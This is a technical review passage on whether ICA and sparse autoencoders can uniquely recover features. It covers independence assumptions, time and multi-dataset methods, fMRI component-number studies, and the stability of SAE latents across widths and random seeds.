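The first row shows the kind of dependence that topographic ICA assumes. The theorem also requires either that at most one source has zero skewness (a measure of asymmetry) or that all the sources have different kurtosis. Sources with random signs have zero skewness, so their kurtosis must differ. The coordinates of the opening section's point on a circle are mean-independent but meet neither version of the condition. The theorem should exclude this case because the circle's axes are arbitrary.

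Ribot and colleagues also prove that if the assumption fails for even one pair, in one direction, A is generally no longer identifiable from cumulants (statistics like skewness and kurtosis, extended to several sources) of any single order. This does not rule out identifying A under other kinds of assumption, such as sparsity.

The theorem helps little with the features in this report's examples. If a feature is either on or off, its average is the probability that it is on, so mean independence between two such features is the same as ordinary independence. "Dog" has an average of 0.25 when "animal" is on and 0 when "animal" is off, so the two features violate the assumption. Mean independence also implies zero correlation, and the proposed algorithm starts by whitening the data, which affects correlated features as it does in ICA.

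Mean independence may suit word embeddings better. Oyama and colleagues found that related ICA components of embeddings tend to be large together, which mean independence allows. Researchers could check the assumption by plotting the average of one component against the value of another, which should give a flat line. Fitting the model to a network would take a lot of computation, because the algorithm estimates a full table of fourth-order statistics, which has about 14.6 billion distinct entries for GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions.

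### Extra data

#### Time

A source that changes slowly can be told apart from one that changes quickly, even if both are Gaussian. Let zₜ be the whitened data at time t. If the sources are uncorrelated with each other, both at the same moment and one step apart, then

E[zₜzₜ₋₁ᵀ] = UΛUᵀ,

where U is the rotation that whitening leaves unknown, and the diagonal matrix Λ lists each source's correlation with its own previous value. If those correlations are 0.9 and 0.1, the equation determines U, apart from order and signs. If they are equal, it gives no information about U, and a longer time lag may help.

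Sources with time structure therefore don't need to be non-Gaussian, but they must still be uncorrelated, because otherwise Λ would not be diagonal.

#### Several datasets

Independent vector analysis applies ICA to several datasets at once, such as brain scans of different people. Anderson, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Vector Analysis*, write the model as

x[k] = A[k]s[k], for datasets k = 1, …, K.

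Each source may depend on its counterparts in the other datasets, but the sources within a dataset must be independent. With two datasets, the correlations between counterparts can be enough to identify Gaussian sources. After whitening, the covariance between the datasets has the form U diag(ρ₁, …, ρₙ)Vᵀ, where ρᵢ is the correlation between the two versions of source i. If the ρᵢ are non-zero and all differ in absolute value, the rotations U and V are determined up to the order and sign of their columns.

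Pandeva and Forré (2022), in *Multi-View Independent Component Analysis with Shared and Individual Sources*, also allow sources that appear in only one dataset. They prove that the data determine how many sources are shared, even with Gaussian noise. This result would be useful for comparing two networks, but the proof again assumes independent sources.

Adding more datasets does not remove the need to assume independence. For any invertible matrix M, we can replace every mixing matrix A[k] with A[k]M⁻¹ and the sources s[k] with Ms[k] without changing the fit. Independent vector analysis rules this out by assuming that the sources within each dataset are independent.

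#### Side information

Nonlinear ICA replaces As with an unknown function, x = f(s). Independence alone can't identify the sources in this model, because infinitely many mixtures of them are also independent. Many methods therefore use an observed side variable u, such as a class label or the place where the data came from, and assume that

p(s | u) = p(s₁ | u) × p(s₂ | u) × … × p(sₙ | u).

The sources only need to be independent given u, so they may be correlated overall. Suppose half of all documents are about food. In those documents, a cooking feature and a wine feature are each on for 20% of tokens, independently of each other, and both are always off in other documents. Over the whole collection, each is on for 10% of tokens and both are on for 2%, twice the 1% we would expect if they were independent. The correlation disappears once we know u, which here is whether the document is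 about food.

It is hard to find a variable u that explains enough of the dependence between sources. A label for food doesn't make "animal" and "dog" independent, and if u were a label for "animal", we would already know one of the features we wanted to find. The variable must also take many values that affect the sources in different ways. For sources that remain dependent given u, Zheng and Zhang require one more value than there are such sources, so 1,000 such features would need 1,001 kinds of text. Even then, the method recovers only the space those features occupy together.

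Zheng and Zhang also give a condition on f that resembles anchor words and needs no side variable. For each source, there must be a set of observed coordinates that have only that source in common. For example, if one coordinate depends on sources 1 and 2 and another on sources 1 and 3, source 1 is the only one they share. Unlike the anchor-word theorem, this result assumes that the sources are independent.

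### More features than dimensions

These theorems differ in how much correlation they allow, but each restricts the mixing in a way that excludes superposition:

| Basis for recovery | Can sources be correlated? | Requirement on the mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor words | Yes | Each source has a coordinate that no other source affects |
| Minimum volume | Yes | Sufficiently scattered |
| Mean independence | No | Square and invertible |
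| Time or several datasets | Not within a dataset | Square and invertible |
| Side variable | Yes, if the variable explains it | At least as many coordinates as sources |

The second requirement implies that the columns of A are linearly independent, which is impossible when there are more columns than dimensions. Adding noise to the model doesn't remove this restriction, since Forré proves that ICA can recover suitable independent sources even under Gaussian noise of any covariance, but only under the same condition. We also can't treat the surplus features as noise, because they are not Gaussian and may be correlated with the features we keep.

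#### Anchor neurons and anchor tokens

The most direct equivalent of an anchor word would be a neuron, or another activation coordinate, that only one feature affects. A layer with 768 coordinates can have at most 768 of these. The anchor method also requires non-negative word probabilities, whereas a feature's direction can have negative entries.

The condition can instead apply to the data. An anchor token would be one on which only one feature is active, so its activation, sᵢaᵢ, points exactly along that feature's direction. Researchers who analyse satellite images make a similar assumption about "pure pixels", which show only one material.

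Anchor tokens, which have only one active feature, are unlikely to exist if many features are usually active at once. The standard version of *SynthSAEBench* has an average of 34 active features per token. If each feature were active rarely and independently of the others, only about 6 tokens in 100 trillion would have exactly one active feature. Correlations could make such tokens more common, but probably not for every feature.

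Even if anchor tokens existed, searching for the outermost points might not find them. In the toy network that arranged five features as a pentagon, non-negative combinations of the five directions cover the whole plane, so no direction lies at an edge. Topic proportions avoid this problem because they add up to 1, while feature strengths have no fixed total.

#### Changing the network to fit the condition

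Sparse recovery can still work under superposition if feature directions are nearly perpendicular. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) found that the directions in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B do not become nearly perpendicular on their own. They fine-tuned the SAE with a penalty on overlapping directions, inserted it into the language model, and then fine-tuned the model around it. Stronger penalties reduced the overlap without significantly changing the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems.

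With 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable. By a standard bound, the root-mean-square cosine between pairs of directions is at least 0.02. That is small, but guarantees of sparse recovery often depend on the largest cosine, and the penalty mainly lowers the average. The experiment also altered the model, so it shows that a network can work with less overlap but doesn't establish that the original network's features were nearly perpendicular.

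### Time structure in language models

Time is the easiest kind of extra data to get from a language model, since each token has neighbours. Researchers have used it in two kinds of SAE, but neither comes with a proof that it recovers the features.

#### Temporal SAEs

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, expect the subject of a text to change slowly and its grammar to change from token to token. They reserve 20% of an SAE's latents for slow information. As in a Matryoshka SAE, these latents must also reconstruct the activation alone. If hₜ lists the slow latents' strengths at token t, the loss also includes the term

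−log[exp(cos(hₜ, hₜ₋₁)) / (sum of exp(cos(hₜ, h′)) over the batch)],

where h′ runs over the previous-token strengths of every example in the batch. The numerator rewards slow latents for staying similar from one token to the next. The denominator penalises similarity to unrelated text, which stops the latents from becoming constant. A second term makes the same comparison in the other direction.

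The team tested these SAEs on exam questions. On Gemma 2 2B, simple classifiers using temporal SAEs identified a question's subject, and which question a token came from, much better than classifiers using ordinary or Matryoshka SAEs. The classifiers identified parts of speech about equally well with all three. The temporal and Matryoshka SAEs each explained 75% of the variance, and the ordinary SAE explained 76%.

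Variants trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model, show how much depends on the comparison. These are the changes in classifier accuracy, in percentage points:

| Change to training | Subject | Which question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a random recent token instead of the previous one | −2 | +11 | −10 |
| Reward similarity without contrasting unrelated text | −7 | −10 | +1 |

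The results are good evidence that time structure can separate slow information from fast. But the subject and the question stay the same throughout a passage, so the tests favour latents trained to stay constant. The tests also don't show whether the slow latents match individual features.

The new term cannot settle that question, because rotating all the slow latents together leaves every cosine unchanged. Features for cooking and wine may both persist through an article about restaurants, and the term does not favor assigning them separate latents. Separating them still depends on reconstruction and sparsity, which can cause hedging and absorption.

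#### Splitting off what the context predicts

*Priors in Time* found that combinations of the previous 500 activations explained up to 80% of the variance of the current one. In a space with as many dimensions as Gemma 2 2B's activations, 500 random directions would explain only about 22% of the variance of an activation with no preferred direction.

Lubana, Rager and co-authors therefore divided each activation into a predictable part and a new part:

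xₜ ≈ D(pₜ + nₜ).

An attention step computes pₜ as a weighted average of codes for earlier tokens, and an ordinary SAE encoder computes nₜ from what remains. Only nₜ has to be sparse, so the model assumes independence over time only for nₜ, the new information. On web text, the method explained 79% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B's activations, the same as a BatchTopK SAE.

The team also separated the activations into slowly and quickly changing halves and compared each with the codes. A score of 1 means that two representations have the same pattern of similarities between tokens:

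| Code | Slow half | Fast half |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New part | 0.19 | 0.75 |

The predictable part also followed the structure of texts. It grouped a story's tokens by event, whereas SAE codes grouped them mainly by word. In "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, the predictable part linked the words according to the correct reading, while the SAE codes followed the misleading one.

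Some of this smoothness comes from the method, since averages over earlier tokens change slowly regardless of the text. The method also mostly avoids the problem of correlated slow features rather than solving it. Nothing makes pₜ sparse, so it shows where an event begins and ends but doesn't identify which features are involved. For the new part, the penalty still treats latents on the same token as independent.

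### Other layers, other models and paired prompts

Crosscoders are SAEs that reconstruct several layers or models from one shared list of strengths, x[k] ≈ D[k]f. They resemble independent vector analysis but don't require sources within a dataset to be independent. Absorption can therefore still occur, because the absorbed solution for "animal" and "dog" can reconstruct every layer perfectly and usually has a lower sparsity penalty.

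Changing the training text may help more than changing the layer. If two features usually occur together in news articles but often appear separately in fiction, training on more fiction reduces the advantage of merging them. This doesn't work for strict hierarchies such as dog and animal, because the dog feature never occurs without the animal feature in any text.

Paired prompts come closest to providing an anchor. If two prompts have strengths s and s′, the difference between their activations is

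x − x′ = A(s − s′).

All features that the prompts share cancel out. If only one feature differs, the result points along that feature's direction, even under superposition and however strongly the feature correlates with others in ordinary text.

It is hard to write two prompts that differ in only one feature. Replacing "dog" with "table" also changes the "animal" feature, and replacing it with "cat" gives the difference between the "dog" and "cat" features. Replacing it with "animal" keeps the "animal" feature on but also changes the input word. The researcher must also know which feature to look for, so paired prompts can check a direction that an SAE has found but cannot produce the initial list of features.

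## How many components should there be, and do they survive a refit?

Researchers must choose the number of components for both ICA and SAEs, and refitting either can produce different components. In brain imaging, where these problems have been studied longest, choosing too few components merges separate brain networks, while choosing too many splits them. Automatic rules for choosing the number often give different answers. Refitting shows which components are reproducible, but a component that merges several networks can also reappear every time. A wider SAE does not just add latents to those of a narrower one, and many latents change when only the random starting weights differ.

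### Merged and split brain networks

A brain network here is a set of regions whose activity rises and falls together. Researchers usually reduce fMRI recordings to the K directions of greatest variance before running ICA, which returns K components.

In *Stable Meta-Networks, Noise, and Artifacts in the Human Connectome*, Wylie, Kronberg and colleagues (2021) fitted ICA to brain recordings of 1,084 people at rest, varying the number of components, K, from 2 to 300. With K = 2, one component combined the visual network with a network for directing attention. The other contained most of a control network in the frontal and parietal lobes, plus parts of the default mode network, which is most active at rest. Clustering methods had already found similar large groupings, so these components reflect real organisation in the brain even though they merge networks.

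As K grew, many components split into recognisable parts, but the splits did not form a clean hierarchy. The network for touch and movement was missing at K = 2 and 3, then appeared complete at K = 4. The left half of the control network disappeared at K = 8 and returned at K = 9. When there are fewer components than sources, the sources that ICA combines or leaves out can change with K. The touch and movement network was in the data even when the fits at low K missed it, since it emerged after three rounds when the team kept K at 2 but repeatedly removed the most stable component and refitted.

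In *Robust Data Driven Model Order Estimation for Independent Component Analysis*, Majeed and Avison (2014) added weak artificial activity to a monkey's resting recordings, with the same time course in every affected voxel. With K = 10 components, one matched the added activity. With K below 9, none did, and with K = 50, two shared it. This was splitting, because the affected voxels had no finer structure to discover. In ordinary recordings, where the true structure is unknown, researchers cannot easily tell such splitting from the discovery of a real sub-network.

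### Peaks at 20 and 70

In *ICA model order selection of task co-activation networks*, Ray, McKay and colleagues (2013) looked for the most informative values of K in BrainMap, a database of published brain imaging results. They fitted ICA to the locations of activity in 8,637 experiments, varying K from 20 to 200 in steps of 10.

BrainMap also labels each experiment by task and mental process, and the team used these labels to score each fit. They calculated how strongly each of 125 labels was associated with each component, grouped labels with similar associations into a tree, and measured how closely the tree reproduced the distances between labels. A perfect match would score 1. The two highest scores were 0.520 at K = 70 and 0.512 at K = 20, compared with an average of 0.473.

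When K rose from 20 to 70, four networks for movement and spatial tasks became 13. The 13 fell into separate groups for tasks such as finger tapping and mental rotation. Five networks for emotion and bodily sensation became 20, with a less clear pattern.

The peak at 70 is not very robust. K = 50 had one of the two lowest scores in the full data, but when the team repeated the analysis on random 90% subsets of the experiments, the average score was nearly flat from 50 to 70. The peak at 20 held up better. When the team used another rule to build the tree, the score hardly varied with K. The score also measures how well the labels fit a tree, not how well the components match the sources.

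Ray and colleagues recommend analysing the same data at several values of K, and do not present 20 or 70 as the true number. Wylie and colleagues similarly treat K as an adjustable scale. This makes sense if networks contain smaller networks. The best number can also depend on the model. LDA predicted *Science* articles best with about 30 topics, while the CTM did best with about 90.

### Automatic criteria

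Several standard criteria choose K by balancing fit against complexity. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) select the K that minimises

AIC = −2 log L + 2p

BIC = −2 log L + p log n,

where L is the likelihood of the data under the best model with K components, p is the number of free parameters and n is the number of observations. Minimum description length (MDL) is closely related to BIC. The Laplace method instead estimates how probable the data are when averaged over all parameter values, which also penalises unnecessary complexity.

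As usually applied to fMRI, AIC, BIC and MDL assume Gaussian sources, although ICA needs non-Gaussian ones. They also treat voxels as independent observations and assume that the noise has no structure. But neighbouring voxels share signal, and researchers often filter out fast fluctuations, which adds structure to the noise.

Majeed and Avison tested the criteria on simulated data with 15 sources. Without filtering, the Laplace estimates were closest on average but varied widely. With filtering and strong noise, all four methods greatly overestimated the number. On real monkey recordings, the default methods in two popular ICA packages gave estimates from about 50 to 170.

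The researchers preferred a resampling method. It repeats PCA on random subsets of the images and counts the principal components that are more stable than those from pure noise filtered in the same way. Its estimates in the simulations were consistent but somewhat biased. For the real recordings, it estimated about 10 components.

Hu, Waters and colleagues (2020), in *Snowball ICA*, found even larger disagreements among four criteria applied to recordings of 50 people. MDL gave 16 components, and the other three gave 648, 806 and 830.

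### Snowball ICA

Hu and colleagues tried to avoid choosing K altogether. They argue that the usual reduction to K directions discards parts of real sources, while a large K keeps more noise and can make widespread networks disappear. Their method builds up components gradually:

1. Run ICA repeatedly on a small part of the data and keep the most stable component as a seed.
2. Add a block of recordings to the seed, run ICA on both together, and replace the seed with the output that most resembles it.
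3. Repeat step 2 until every block has contributed. The result is a finished component.
4. Subtract that component from the data and look for another seed. Stop when no stable seed remains.

The subtraction affects only the search for seeds. Step 2 always uses the original recordings, so components can overlap.

In a simulation with 29 sources, Snowball recovered 26. FastICA recovered only 9 with K = 29 components, so knowing the true number of sources was not enough. Its best result was 20, with K = 400. A source counted as recovered if its correlation with a component exceeded 0.4, which is a lenient standard. On real recordings, Snowball's components had higher kurtosis than those from standard software, but this does not show that they are closer to the true sources.

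Snowball took about 30 hours, compared with 17 minutes for one of the standard packages. It also replaces K with other settings, including the block size, the stability threshold and the number of components to fit when looking for seeds. For one network, different settings produced very different seeds, with an average similarity of 0.25, but the finished components were much more alike, at 0.82. Every round still uses ICA, so the method does not solve the problem of correlated sources.

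### Icasso: which components come back?

Snowball ICA measures stability with Icasso, a method that Johan Himberg and co-authors developed in the early 2000s. Icasso deals with a practical difficulty in comparing fits, which is that ICA returns components in arbitrary order and with arbitrary signs. It has four steps:

1. Fit ICA many times, from different random starting points or on resampled data.
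2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of components from all the fits, ignoring its sign.
3. Put the most similar components together first, and continue until K clusters remain.
4. Score each cluster by its average internal similarity minus its average similarity to components in other clusters.

A component scores 1 if every run recovers it identically and it is unrelated to the others. Researchers keep the tight clusters, often those scoring above 0.9. Rerunning the algorithm from different starting points shows whether it reaches the same answer each time, and resampling the data shows whether the answer depends on which people took part.

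Wylie and colleagues resampled their participants 50 times for each K. The median stability score stayed above 0.95 even at K = 300, but some components were unstable at much smaller K. At K = 30, the lowest score was 0.66.

#### A stable component can still be merged

The median was also above 0.95 at K = 2, where both components combined parts of different networks. The median of two scores is their average, and neither score can exceed 1, so both must have been above 0.9. The merges were stable because only two components were available to describe the whole brain, and ICA merged much the same parts in every sample.

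An SAE with too few latents can also make the same error in every fit. In the earlier example of hedging, the best single latent was the parent feature plus 0.30 of the child, and successful training would find that mixture every time. ICA's errors on correlated sources can also be stable, because whitening distorts the directions the same way in each fit.

A high score therefore shows that the data, method and settings together determine a component, but the component may not be a single source. The settings can matter a lot. When Wylie and colleagues first reduced the data to 30 directions instead of two, but still asked for two components, ICA returned two unrelated components centred outside the brain's grey matter.

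A low score is also ambiguous. A network that is about to divide as K increases may appear whole in some samples and in two parts in others, which lowers its score even if both descriptions are reasonable. To allow for this, the team averaged each component's score with those of its closest matches at neighbouring values of K. This raised many of the lowest scores, though some components remained unstable.

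### How wide should a sparse autoencoder be?

The number of components can vary much more in an SAE than in ICA. Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find a canonical set of latents, meaning a unique and complete list of units that cannot be divided further. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a set of SAE latents is complete and whether the latents are indivisible.

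Stitching tests whether a smaller SAE is complete by moving latents into it from a larger one. If adding a latent improves the reconstruction, it carries information that the smaller SAE missed. If adding it makes the reconstruction worse, it overlaps with existing latents and should replace them. Testing every combination would take too long, so the cosine similarity between decoder directions serves as a guide. For GPT-2 Small, a latent counted as new if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

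The experiments used eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B. The larger SAEs contained new latents, so the smaller SAEs were incomplete. The larger SAEs also contained replacements for latents in the smaller ones. Some replacements were more specific versions of one old latent, but others resembled several at once.

A toy example shows why a larger SAE might combine features. Suppose each image has one of three colours and one of three shapes. An SAE with six latents can represent every colour and shape separately. With nine latents, it can instead have one for each combination, such as "blue square". The larger SAE then needs one active latent for a blue square instead of two, so its L1 penalty is lower, as with the diagonal latent in the opening section. It reconstructs the image equally well, but it merges colour with shape and splits "blue" across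 three latents. This can happen even if colour and shape are independent.

To test whether latents can be divided, the team trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It broke down a latent for "Einstein" into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. These parts often resembled latents from smaller SAEs. This is good evidence that the directions share components, but it does not prove that the network represents Einstein only as a combination. "Einstein" could be a separate feature whose direction is close to those of related features, as Prieto and colleagues found for words that occur together.

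Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task, which also means choosing between more hedging and more absorption.

### The same data with a different seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on Pythia-160M, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

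The latents have no natural order, so the researchers used the Hungarian algorithm to pair each latent with a different latent in the other SAE in the way that maximizes average similarity. They did this once for encoder directions and once for decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

Only 42% of latents were shared between SAEs. The figure was 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

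Latents without a match were harder to describe on average, but many had clear meanings. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single SAE can therefore miss interpretable latents that another training run would find.

The overlap between seeds fell as the researchers increased the number of latents or allowed more of them to be active, and rose with longer training. It was also higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for Top-k SAEs. The researchers attribute the differences between seeds to the many local optima of the SAE loss. These differences are a poor result by the standard Nelson and colleagues adopted, although that standard assumes unlimited data.

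### Unstable latents in a reproducible subspace

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (June 2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues described in more detail what changes between seeds. They trained 96 Top-k SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own.

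About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs. About 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Unstable latents were active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. Their descriptions more often mentioned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

Unstable latents also contributed less to the reconstruction. To compensate for how rarely they fire, the team removed four of them for every stable one. Even so, removing the stable latents did much more damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions when the team inserted the reconstruction into the model. An unstable latent could still matter for a particular question, even if it rarely fires.

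#### Comparison with the ambiguity in ISA

Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, but the subspace they covered did. The main directions of one SAE's unstable latents accounted for nearly as much of a second SAE's unstable latents as the second SAE's own main directions did. This resembles ISA, where the data determine a group's subspace but not the axes inside it.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. The directions of 80 features were unrestricted, and the other 20 lay in one shared plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. Latents for the 80 unrestricted features reappeared in almost every run, while those for the 20 in the plane reappeared about 25% of the time.

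The ambiguity differs slightly from the one in ISA, because these artificial data contain evidence about the individual directions. If the simulation picks eight different features at random, about 34% of activations contain exactly one feature from the plane. Subtracting the other seven leaves a vector in that feature's direction. The team partly recovered the 20 directions in a similar way, by grouping examples with one active unstable latent, although the SAEs did not find the individual features reliably.

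The matching rule also makes a pure rotation within a plane hard to detect, because a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of nearly 46 degrees. Suppose two SAEs each cover the plane with four latents, one in each direction along two perpendicular axes. However far we rotate one set, every latent is within 45 degrees of one in the other set, so they all count as matches. A reappearance rate of 25% must therefore involve more than such a rotation. The SAEs may have used too few latents for the plane, or latents that pointed partly out of it.

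In GPT-2, the unstable subspace is also far larger than a typical ISA group. By effective rank, the unstable latents used 59–65% of the 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500, while the stable ones used about 80%. There are five times as many stable latents, which may explain some of the gap, since a larger set of directions tends to cover a space more evenly. The unstable subspace could contain many small groups, each with its own ambiguity, but these measurements do not identify them. Gerasimov and colleagues say that the mechanism may not explain every unstable latent.

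#### Is the most reproducible SAE the best?

The type of SAE made a large difference to stability:

| SAE | Average active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| Top-k | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| Learned cut-off for each latent (JumpReLU) | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The SAE with the L1 penalty was by far the most reproducible, but that does not make its latents more accurate. In the parent and child example, the L1 penalty always favours the absorbed solution, so separate runs could agree on the same error. Top-k SAEs became more stable when fewer latents could be active, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs mix features when too few latents can be active. Choosing settings for stability alone could therefore make hedging or absorption worse.

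Stability is still useful as a check. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, had few stable latents, but automatic descriptions of their latents could score well. A convincing description is therefore stronger evidence if the latent also reappears when the SAE is refit.

The team also pooled latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and used the most reproducible ones to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one, and its latents were more stable. This selection method resembles keeping the tight clusters in Icasso, and it would also keep any errors that recur across SAEs.

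### Does more data help?

In the main Top-k setting on GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

In October 2026, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on smaller samples with references trained on 500 million activations. They used the same strict matching rule as Paulo and Belrose. These are the shares of latents that matched the reference in Gemma 2 2B:

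| Training activations | BatchTopK | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction quality came close to the reference's much sooner, often by 25 million activations. Two SAEs can therefore reconstruct activations about equally well even when most of their latents don't match. Under a looser test, which required only that pairing by encoder and pairing by decoder give a latent the same partner, agreement for BatchTopK was already 67% at 5 million activations.

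Two of the three matched pairs the paper gives as examples have the same index number in both SAEs. With thousands of latents, that would be very unlikely unless both runs had started from the same weights. If so, the shares in the table are probably higher than they would be for runs with different seeds. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about comparisons between the Gemma Scope SAEs, which all started from the same seed.

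Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the activations learns the same directions as one trained on all of them. The proof assumes that training finds the best solution and that every best solution has the same latents, up to order. The second assumption is called identifiability, and adding data cannot make it true.

### When are two latents the same?

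All these percentages depend on what counts as a match. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (November 2026) compared three definitions: similar decoder directions, activity on the same inputs, and similar effects on the model's output.

These definitions can conflict completely. If an SAE splits "animal" into one latent for land animals and one for sea animals, the two latents may have the same direction but never be active together. Conversely, two features that always occur together at the same strength have identical activity, even if their directions are perpendicular.

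One-to-one matching also handles splitting and absorption badly, because a latent may correspond to parts of several others. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore use optimal transport, which allows fractional matches. The method gives each latent a weight equal to its share of the SAE's total average squared strength. It then moves the weight from one SAE's latents to the other's so as to minimize the average difference in activity between matched latents, weighted by the amount moved.

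In the parent and child example, where "animal" is on alone for 30% of tokens and with "dog" for 10%, the correct latents have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the absorbed ones have weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The cheapest plan is:

| | Absorbed: "animal" without "dog" | Absorbed: "animal" and "dog" together |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: "animal" | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Correct: "dog" | 0 | 0.2 |

A quarter of the weight of the correct "animal" latent goes to the combined latent, the same as the fraction of animal tokens that are about dogs. A one-to-one match would pair the two "animal" latents and hide this difference. In a full SAE, the weights are harder to interpret because thousands of other latents can also receive some of the weight.

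In a very small model trained on children's stories, two latents from different SAEs both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". The plan sent 98.75% of the first latent's weight to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's weight. Almost all of the first latent therefore corresponded to part of the second, which was broader.

The team also compared SAEs trained with different seeds on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and a larger story model. Strong latents that held about half of the total weight accounted for 16–29% of the disagreement, while weak latents that held a tenth of the weight accounted for 28–40%. This agrees with the finding that unstable latents tend to activate rarely and contribute little to reconstruction, although here the team compared activity instead of decoder directions.
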